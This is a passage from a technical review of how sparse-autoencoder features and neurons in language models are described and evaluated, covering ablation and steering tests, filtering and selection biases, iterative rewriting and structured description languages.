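average effect on fitting passages = c × average effect where the feature is active

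A small average effect may mean that the feature has little influence, or that it has a strong influence but is inactive on most of the passages.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, removes this ambiguity by studying features that are almost always active when they should be. The prompts, given to the small model GPT-2, are sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on 2,000 of these prompts and found features that are strongly active when a particular name is the recipient. Munigety then selected the ten features that best distinguished prompts where a name is the recipient from prompts where the same name is the giver, and varied the place, the object, the word order and the other name. All ten features activated on every prompt where their name was the recipient, so descriptions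 such as "Mary is the recipient" had a consistency of 1 on this narrow set of prompts.

The effect of removing these features varied widely. Munigety measured the model's preference for the right name as a difference in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens, and found an average of about 3.7. Ablating the feature for Jane reduced this preference by 1.16, while ablating the one for Eve reduced it by only 0.30. Features that activate equally reliably can therefore differ almost fourfold in their effect.

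A second experiment changed the sentence structure, as in "After Mary and Tom arrived at the park, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features remained strongly active, but the average effect of ablation fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The table gives the drop in preference from both experiments for three of the features.

| Recipient | First experiment | Second experiment, original structure | Second experiment, new structure |
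|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mary | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Adam | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sid | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The effects for Adam and Sid differ considerably between the two experiments, even with the original structure, so the individual numbers are rough. The drop in the last column is still large for both names, and measuring activation alone would not have revealed it.

Munigety argues that the model has redundant ways to find the right name, because it still answered 98 percent of prompts correctly with fifteen name features removed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since each feature mainly affects prompts about its own name and a typical prompt may have lost only one or two relevant features.

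The study also reports a correlation of −0.56 between a feature's causal effect and its selectivity, which is how much more active the feature is when its name is the recipient than when it is the giver. All ten features had the same activation rate, so this correlation can't show whether more consistent features have weaker effects. A correlation of this size could also easily arise by chance among ten features.

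The weaker effects may not matter for monitoring. After the change in structure, the features still perfectly separated prompts where their name was the recipient from prompts without the name. That distinction is easy, but it illustrates why detecting a concept and suppressing it require different evidence. The model, the task and the SAE are all very small, so the gap may be a different size in a current model.

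### Early evidence from swapping activations

Huang and colleagues had already separated these two questions in 2023. Besides testing when GPT-2 XL's neurons activate, they tested whether the neurons carry the concepts in GPT-4's descriptions. For neurons described as responding to years, the test would work like this:

1. Give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the neurons' activations.
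2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neurons' activations with the recorded ones.
3. Check whether the model now answers 2001 instead of 2024.

Researchers ran tests of this kind on groups of neurons with descriptions about numbers, verbs, times and places. The tasks included converting units, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. The researchers ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's descriptions scored, swapped a given percentage from the top, and compared the effect with that of swapping randomly chosen neurons. On most tasks, the effects were about the same. Only the neurons described as responding to numbers did better than the randomly chosen ones.

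A different ranking worked much better. Its top neurons were highly active on the relevant tokens in the test prompts and much less active on other tokens. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80 percent of the causal effect. In effect, this ranking selected neurons for high consistency and activation specificity on the test prompts. So reliable activation may well be a useful clue to causal influence, and part of the problem with GPT-4's descriptions was probably that they didn't identify the neurons that activate reliably.

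But the successful groups contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron had the expected effect. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A neuron with an accurate description may contribute to a computation, but too little to change the answer alone.

The 73 percent recovery in the simulation test by Tigges and colleagues is a much better result for neurons, but that test measures how well a description predicts a neuron's activations. Huang and colleagues instead tested whether swapping the activations changes the model's answer in the way the description implies.

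### Steering

Researchers also test a feature's influence by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's internal state while it writes:

new state = old state + α·m·d

Here d is the feature's direction, m is a typical scale for the feature, such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength. Steering bypasses the part of the SAE that determines when the feature is active. In the earlier example of absorption, the mathematics feature is inactive on algebra but still has the right direction for mathematics, so it could steer the model towards mathematics despite a consistency of only 0.70. A feature may also reliably detect a concept while its direction has little influence on what the model writes.

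*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. Each SAE gets an interpretability score, which is a type of detection score averaged over many features. It also gets a steering score. For the latter, a language model rates the steered text on whether it expresses the concept in the description, follows the instructions and is fluent. The study then compares the SAEs in pairs. Kendall's tau is, apart from an adjustment for ties,

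τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked in opposite ways) / all pairs

The result was 0.30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means the SAE with the higher interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected if the scores were unrelated.

The association between interpretability and steering scores was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 where about 50 features were active per token. At about 520 active features, tau was −0.22, but each of these groups had only 15 SAEs, so the negative result could be due to chance. The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified. This greatly improved the steering scores, but they were no longer associated with interpretability.

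In these numbers, the SAE with better-scoring descriptions is also the better one for steering only slightly more than half the time. They don't directly measure the link between consistency and steering, because a detection score can be high while consistency is very low, and because the study compares whole SAEs, not individual features.

Features with similar descriptions can behave very differently. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike in their standard summaries. In each group, only one feature had a steering effect on a given prompt. For "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features looked as if they could be about blue, but closer inspection showed that one was not specific to blue. The researchers chose the groups to illustrate this problem, so the groups don't show how common it is.

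### Descriptions of a feature's effects

A description based on activating examples may be the wrong kind for predicting how a feature affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on text about business competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

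Two methods were tried for describing a feature's effects on the model's output. One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's final state into token scores, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The other amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then writes a description from each list.

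In a test of how well descriptions capture a feature's effect on the output, a judge saw three sets of text, one generated while the feature was amplified and two while random features were. The judge had to pick the set that matched the description, which guessing would get right a third of the time. For one group of Gemma-2-2B features, the judge chose correctly 49 percent of the time using descriptions based on activating examples, compared with 57 and 55 percent using descriptions from the two output-based methods.

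The order was reversed for inputs. On neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions based on activating examples succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 and 74 percent. A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if average activation was higher on the first five. These success rates are not consistency scores, because a description would pass even if its feature activated on just one of the five fitting sentences and none of the others, which is a consistency of 0.2.

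Descriptions that combine information about a feature's inputs and its effects on the output generally gave the best results on both tests, but their consistency scores are harder to interpret. If the description of the business feature mentions both competition and war, a writer might produce several sentences about historical battles. The feature could stay inactive on all of them even though the description is right about its effect on the output. Before concluding that such a feature is unreliable, a researcher should measure consistency using only the part of the description about inputs.

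## Filtering, selecting and repairing descriptions

A researcher can discard a description that scores badly, replace it with a better-scoring candidate, or rewrite it and test it again. All three approaches depend on a score that contains random error and usually doesn't measure consistency. The descriptions that researchers keep therefore tend to look better than they are.

### Discarding descriptions below a cutoff

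*SAEVerbalizer* uses an unusually detailed filter. Meng and colleagues train a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, without activating examples, which requires many features with good descriptions. Neuronpedia has plenty of descriptions, but their quality varies. The team checked 200 random features from an SAE for Gemma-3-27B by hand and found no clear pattern in the activating examples of 155. Of the other 45 features, only 23 had an accurate description, or 11.5 percent of the full sample.

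The team therefore filtered Neuronpedia's descriptions in two stages, using the language model Qwen3-30B as the judge. In the first stage, the judge receives a description and up to twelve activating examples, each with its most active token marked. For each example, it outputs yes or no for whether the description fits the marked token. It also rates, from 1 to 5, both how clearly the marked tokens share a single role and how specific the description is.

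The second stage uses up to eight examples and tests more strictly whether the description gives the feature one meaning. When a description is a list, an example matches in the first stage if it fits any item, so a list of unrelated words could match every example. The second stage gives such a list a low rating.

| Standard | Examples | Both ratings | Examples that match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage | up to 12 | at least 3 | at least 75% |
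| Second stage, for training | up to 8 | at least 4 | at least 87.5% |
| Second stage, "gold" | up to 8 | 5 | at least 87.5% |

The team applied the filter to twelve SAEs with about 262,000 features each. Judging by the sizes of the training and test sets, at least 19 percent of features passed in three of the SAEs, and about 5 to 10 percent passed in three others. The second group includes the SAE that the team had inspected by hand, so the filter was about as strict as the human check. The team also looked at 50 random pairs that had passed and found them generally sound.

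Meng and colleagues varied the amount of training data, the prompt and the way they inserted the feature's direction, but they didn't compare filtered with unfiltered training data, so it's unclear how much the filter improved the results. Their best model's descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52 percent of test features that met the training standard, and for 56 percent of those that met the gold standard. The criterion for agreement was lenient, since a description counted as agreeing even if it was broader or narrower than Neuronpedia's.

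The filter tests how well a description matches activating examples, so it can't detect when a feature fails to activate on text that fits the description. In one of the team's examples, the most active token is always "forever", but Neuronpedia describes the feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states". Every activating example fits this description, so the description would get a perfect match rate even if the feature never activated on "permanent" or "eternal". The specificity rating may catch some descriptions like this.

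Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a cutoff to choose features for a detector of AI-generated text. The detector is a simple classifier that uses SAE features, and it explains each decision with the descriptions of the features that contributed most. To score a description, a language model reads it and predicts which band of activation strength each of 50 documents falls into. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted bands and the real ones. The classifier can use only features whose descriptions score at least 0.7.

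Earlier work had instead removed a fixed number of the worst-scoring features. Dugan and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee the remaining features are interpretable. If an SAE has 10,000 badly described features, removing the worst 1,000 leaves 9,000.

The cutoff reduced accuracy only slightly in most of their tests. On a varied collection of human and AI-generated text, the version with fine-tuned SAEs had an F1 score of 92.2 percent with and without the cutoff. For the version without fine-tuning, the cutoff lowered the F1 score from 88.9 to 80.9 percent.

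The team also tested whether the reasons were accurate by having a language model rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time, then measuring how much the detector's output changed. If the descriptions are right, removing the properties of more important features should change the output more. The correlation between importance and change was higher with the cutoff in all six comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.11. This is fairly good evidence that the cutoff removes some misleading descriptions.

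But the rewriting test can't show that a description is too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If its description is "the word 'Tom'", removing every "Tom" from a document turns the feature off, as the description predicts. The description could also get a perfect score if the test documents never contain "Tom" in other contexts. In an informal check, the team had language models turn some descriptions into search patterns. About half the patterns matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

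The same cutoff can mean different things in different studies. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also uses 0.7, but for a detection score, where guessing gets 0.5 rather than the roughly zero it gets on the rank correlation used by Dugan and colleagues. Neither cutoff guarantees any particular level of consistency, as the earlier example with 9,400 misses shows for detection scores.

### Errors from a small number of tests

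A researcher can avoid that problem by filtering on consistency itself, but then the number of tests matters. Suppose each feature gets ten test passages and passes if it activates on at least nine. If c is its true consistency and the passages are independent, then

chance of passing = 10·c⁹·(1 − c) + c¹⁰

The table shows how many of 1,000 features would pass this test and how many would pass one that requires 90 activations out of 100.

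| True consistency | Pass with 9 of 10 | Pass with 90 of 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 46 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 544 | 99 |
| 0.95 | 914 | 989 |

With ten passages, about 46 of 1,000 features with a consistency of 0.6 pass, and about 86 of 1,000 with a consistency of 0.95 fail. Passing unreliable features does more damage when most features are unreliable. If an SAE has 8,000 features with a consistency of 0.6 and 2,000 with a consistency of 0.95, about 371 of the unreliable features and 1,828 of the reliable ones pass, so 17 percent of those that pass are unreliable.

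The scores of the features that passed are also too high, averaging 0.96 when their true consistency averages 0.89. The unreliable features' scores are especially inflated, averaging 0.91, because these features passed only by doing unusually well on their ten passages.

Testing these features again on fresh passages would correct the average to about 0.89, since luck on the first ten passages doesn't carry over to the next ten. A researcher could also use the second test as another filter. Only about 17 of the 371 unreliable features would pass again, along with about 1,670 of the 1,828 reliable ones, so the unreliable share would fall from 17 percent to 1 percent. But the second-test scores of the features that passed would then be too high as well, and an unbiased average would require a third set of passages.

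Another solution is to apply the cutoff to the lower end of the Wilson interval instead of to the score. With ten passages, the lower end is 0.72 even for a perfect score, so no feature could meet a cutoff of 0.8. A feature that activates on every passage would need at least 16 passages to meet that cutoff, or 35 to meet a cutoff of 0.9. With 100 passages, 88 activations are enough for a cutoff of 0.8. A feature with a true consistency of exactly 0.8 then passes about 2.5 percent of the time, while one with a consistency of 0.95 almost always passes.

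This rule makes features less likely to pass by luck, but on existing text it penalizes features for rare concepts. If a corpus contains only 12 passages about a concept, the concept's feature can't meet the cutoff of 0.8 even if it activates on all of them. Passages written for the test could fill the gap, but they would be less natural.

### Which features remain

Filters tend to favour simple and common features. Meng and colleagues found that features with low index numbers passed their filter more often. They link this to the Matryoshka design of their SAEs, which prioritises low-numbered features during training. These features were also easier for their best model, whose descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's for 80.5 percent of the low-numbered gold features, compared with 56 percent of gold features from the whole SAE. On a smaller SAE for the same layer, though, agreement was lower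 for the low-numbered features, at 56.5 percent compared with 65.9 percent.

Some studies select common features before writing descriptions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of image models, divides each image into 16 patches and keeps only features that are active on more than 320 patches across the collection. It then ranks the remaining features by their average activation over all images and describes the top 200. The average includes images on which the feature is inactive, so a feature that activates at strength 1 on every tenth image ranks above one that activates at strength 10 on every thousandth. Tian and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their exclusions may bias their results towards simpler features.

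Such rules are reasonable, since a description based on three examples would be mostly guesswork. But an average over the remaining features doesn't represent the whole SAE. If only 10 percent of features were selected and a method describes 80 percent of those well, it has good descriptions for 8 percent of the SAE's features. The 90 percent that were not selected may include rare features that matter in a safety audit, such as one that activates only on requests for a particular poison. A study should report how many features it started with and how many it removed at each step.

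How much the removed features matter also depends on what the descriptions are used for. The AI-text detector uses only features that passed the cutoff, so the reasons it gives can still cover everything the classifier relies on. But when researchers use descriptions to explain an existing language model, the model still uses the features they discarded.

### Choosing the best of many descriptions

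Researchers can write several descriptions of each feature and keep the best one, rather than discard a feature whose description is bad. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce did this for all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

Their method has four steps:

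1. Run a large collection of web text and chat conversations through the model, and collect the passages with the strongest activations for each neuron.
2. Have an explainer write many descriptions, changing the selection of 10 to 20 passages each time so that the descriptions differ.
3. Give each description a simulation score on 25 other passages, 20 with very strong activations and five chosen at random.
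4. Keep the description with the highest score.

A large general-purpose model would have been too slow to predict activations for so many descriptions, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a small scorer in two rounds. They trained a first scorer on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to pick the best description for each of 2,000 other neurons, and trained the final scorer on the selected descriptions. They also fine-tuned the explainer on these descriptions, and it wrote 25 descriptions for each set of activations in the published database. The total cost was about 4.6 cents per neuron.

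Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can have very different scores. For one neuron, a description about "specific delimited terms" scored 0.04 and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The highest-scoring description, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86. An explainer that wrote only one description could easily have missed this pattern.

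The gains from extra candidates shrink quickly after the first few. Variety among the candidates seems to matter too. Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering, or putting more worked examples in the prompt, lowered the scores of the best descriptions. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the candidates more alike.

Choosing the highest score also selects for luck, as a cutoff does. Suppose a researcher has 25 descriptions of a feature, all with a true consistency of 0.6, and tests each on its own ten passages. The chance that at least one scores 0.9 or more is

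1 − (1 − 0.046)²⁵ ≈ 0.69

The researcher would then probably report a score of at least 0.9 for a description with a consistency of 0.6. Choi and colleagues checked for this kind of bias by scoring the selected descriptions of 100 neurons on new passages, and the average score fell by only 0.04. Their score uses the activation on every token in 25 passages, so it is probably less noisy than a count out of ten.

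Choi and colleagues also used new passages to compare their automatic descriptions with those of a human expert, who had access to the scorer and could revise each description. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. Part of the difference may come from the number of attempts, since the explainer wrote 25 descriptions per neuron and the expert tried about three. The scorer was also fine-tuned on descriptions like the explainer's, which may have raised their scores. With a different scorer that had not been fine-tuned, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, so the advantage didn't depend entirely on the fine-tuning.

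The main limitation, shared by all top-and-random tests, is that the score rarely tests for misses. Choi and colleagues noticed the practical effect when people used their descriptions to study the model. They concluded that descriptions should also predict related contexts in which a feature is inactive, and that these predictions need a separate score.

Selecting by consistency alone might favor the narrowest description. A better rule would be to set a minimum activation specificity and choose the most consistent description that meets it.

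### Rewriting descriptions that fail

If none of the candidates is good, a researcher can use the failed tests to write a new description. Two features from He and colleagues have descriptions that fail such tests. Neuronpedia describes the Dart feature discussed earlier as being about web development instructions, but texts written from that description don't activate it. Another feature is described as "third-person singular verbs", and texts written from that description don't activate it either, but it does respond to the word "Hates" in film titles.

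A low score alone would show that these descriptions are wrong, but not how to fix them. A useful next test for the second feature would compare "Hates" in a film title, "Hates" in an ordinary sentence, and another verb in a film title.

Several automated systems run such tests in a loop. In *SAGE*, Han and colleagues divide the work among language models. One writes a description from activating examples, another designs a text to test it, and a third examines the activations. A reviewer decides whether to accept, reject or refine the description, and the loop continues until the reviewer accepts one.

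*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop with more systematic controls. For each proposed description, an agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 closely matched texts that should not. It scores the description in seven ways, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two groups, and revises it based on the results. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds, for example five, or earlier if the best description stops changing and no new counterexamples appear. If two clearly different descriptions do about equally well, the system labels the feature polysemantic.

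The matched texts make this useful for consistency because, like the two sets of prompts in *From Input to Output*, they help the agent distinguish descriptions that are too broad from those that are too narrow.

Repeated testing creates the same problem as choosing among many candidates. Suppose an agent tries up to five versions of a description, each with a true consistency of 0.6. If it tests each version on ten new passages and stops when at least nine activate the feature, it has a 21 percent chance of accepting one of them. The agent may also learn to write descriptions that score well without being more accurate, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent seems to have done. The final description should therefore be tested on passages that were not used in the loop, preferably with a different language model as writer or judge.

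Rewriting a description also can't repair a feature that activates erratically. *DECODE* first sorts failures by cause, which avoids many rounds of rewriting for features whose activating examples share no pattern.

### Several descriptions for one feature

When a feature responds to several unrelated things, a single description must omit some of them or become too broad. Two systems give such features several descriptions.

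In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues start with 1,000 passages from the top 1 percent of a feature's activations. They convert each passage into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the passages into five groups by the similarity of their embeddings. A language model then describes each group from its 20 strongest passages.

To test a description, a language model writes ten texts about the concept. The AUROC score is the chance that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than a random text from a set of 1,000. A score of 0.5 means the written texts don't tend to activate the feature more strongly than random ones. Like clarity, AUROC uses no firing threshold. The table compares PRISM with the best method that writes one description per feature.

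| Features | Best single description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE features | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column favours PRISM because it gets five attempts per feature and the other methods get one. With ten written texts and 1,000 random ones, the score of a useless description varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five useless descriptions would average about 0.61. PRISM's 0.85 for GPT-2 XL is far above this, which means that many of those neurons have at least one good description. The evidence for Llama is weaker because its 0.71 is closer to 0.61. Ten texts about one concept also vary less than independent texts would, so the best of five useless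 descriptions could average more than 0.61.

The average is more relevant for someone who wants to rely on all five descriptions, and it beats the best single description only for GPT-2 XL, by 0.01. PRISM does worst on SAE features, possibly because many of them have one main meaning, so dividing their examples into five groups produces distinctions that are irrelevant to the feature. Kopf and colleagues also found that using more groups improved the best description but lowered the average.

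When a feature has several descriptions, as with the neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, researchers should measure consistency for each description separately, but activation specificity for the whole set.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives a neuron several descriptions and rewrites each one. A language model first writes a broad account of the neuron's strongest activations. Another splits that account into single conditions, such as "activates on the '#' symbol in code comments", and the system groups conditions with similar meanings. It then rewrites one description per group for up to five rounds. Each round produces eight versions, and the system keeps the one with the highest simulation score.

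The system found about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average score in all twelve layers tested, by about 0.05 in Llama and 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. For example, the average score in layer 5 of Llama rose from 0.45 to 0.51.

These gains don't show that feedback from earlier rounds helped, because the comparison was with descriptions that weren't rewritten. With up to 40 versions to choose from, some improvement is likely even if the feedback doesn't help. A fairer comparison would be with the best of 40 independent descriptions. The gains may also be partly luck if the final scores come from the passages that guided the rewriting. The drop of 0.04 that Choi and colleagues found on new passages is nearly as large as the gain in Llama. Liu and colleagues ran NeuronScope only on the 200 most frequently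 active neurons in each layer, so it may work differently on neurons that are rarely active.

Having more descriptions doesn't ensure that each is narrow enough. An older-style description of one Llama neuron lists American cities such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university or state. NeuronScope gives the same neuron three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns and cities anywhere in the world. If the older description is right, the neuron is probably inactive on most of the world's place names, so the last description would have very low consistency.

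### A structured language for descriptions

Some descriptions fail because their wording is vague. *Semantic Regexes* replaces ordinary prose with a small formal language, modelled on the search patterns programmers use. Its authors examined thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added a component to the language whenever they found a common pattern it couldn't express.

| Component | What it matches | Example |
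|---|---|---|
| Symbol | an exact string | "color" |
| Lexeme | all forms of a word | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field | a category of meaning | "red" and "blue" for the field of colours |
| Context | a pattern only in a particular setting | "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple" |

Components can follow one another, be optional or serve as alternatives. A feature that activates on times followed by "p.m." has the description `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`. Its prose description was "reference to time, specifically indicating hours in the 'p.m.' format".

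The structured descriptions did about as well as prose on the automatic scores. On clarity, the score most similar to consistency, they were clearly better than one of the two prose methods and at worst slightly worse than the other in all three SAEs tested. Their main benefit is that they are shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for the two prose methods.

Structured descriptions are also more repeatable than prose. When the explainer received different samples of the same feature's activating examples, it produced identical structured descriptions 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 and 0.0 percent for prose. These figures overstate the difference in how consistent the meaning is, since two prose descriptions can differ by a word and still lead to the same prediction. But the repeatability does make it easier to notice when two features have the same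 description.

A user study tested whether people could predict activations from the descriptions. Twenty-four AI experts saw descriptions of 12 features, some structured and some in prose. For each feature, they wrote three phrases that should activate it and one similar phrase that should not. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the fourth. Structured descriptions scored at least as high as prose descriptions for 9 of the 12 features.

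Some participants' answers show how a prose description can mislead. Everyone who saw the structured description of the "p.m." feature included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who saw the prose description wrote about an evening time without it. Another feature activates on "expected to" and similar phrases. Its prose description added that the phrase indicates a prediction about the future, which led one participant to think wrongly that "the phrase expected to" would not activate it.

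The study is small, and the researchers chose features that had accurate descriptions of both kinds, so it shows how well people understand good descriptions. It also doesn't measure consistency, because one strongly activating phrase out of three was enough for a high score.

Short descriptions can also omit important details. One feature responds to days of the week within full sentences, but its structured description mentions only the days. Many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. Another feature responds to the names of famous musicians, but its description, `[:field musician:]`, wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it. The language can clearly describe a polysemantic feature with two alternative triggers, but when a feature has many unrelated triggers, the explainer produces a long, incoherent list.

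Structured descriptions can make consistency easier to measure. If a description uses only symbols and lexemes, such as `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, an ordinary program can find nearly every matching passage in a corpus. The researcher can then count how many activate the feature, as Bricken and colleagues could have done with Arabic script, without relying on a language model that may misjudge which passages fit. Descriptions that use fields or contexts still need a judge to decide which passages match.
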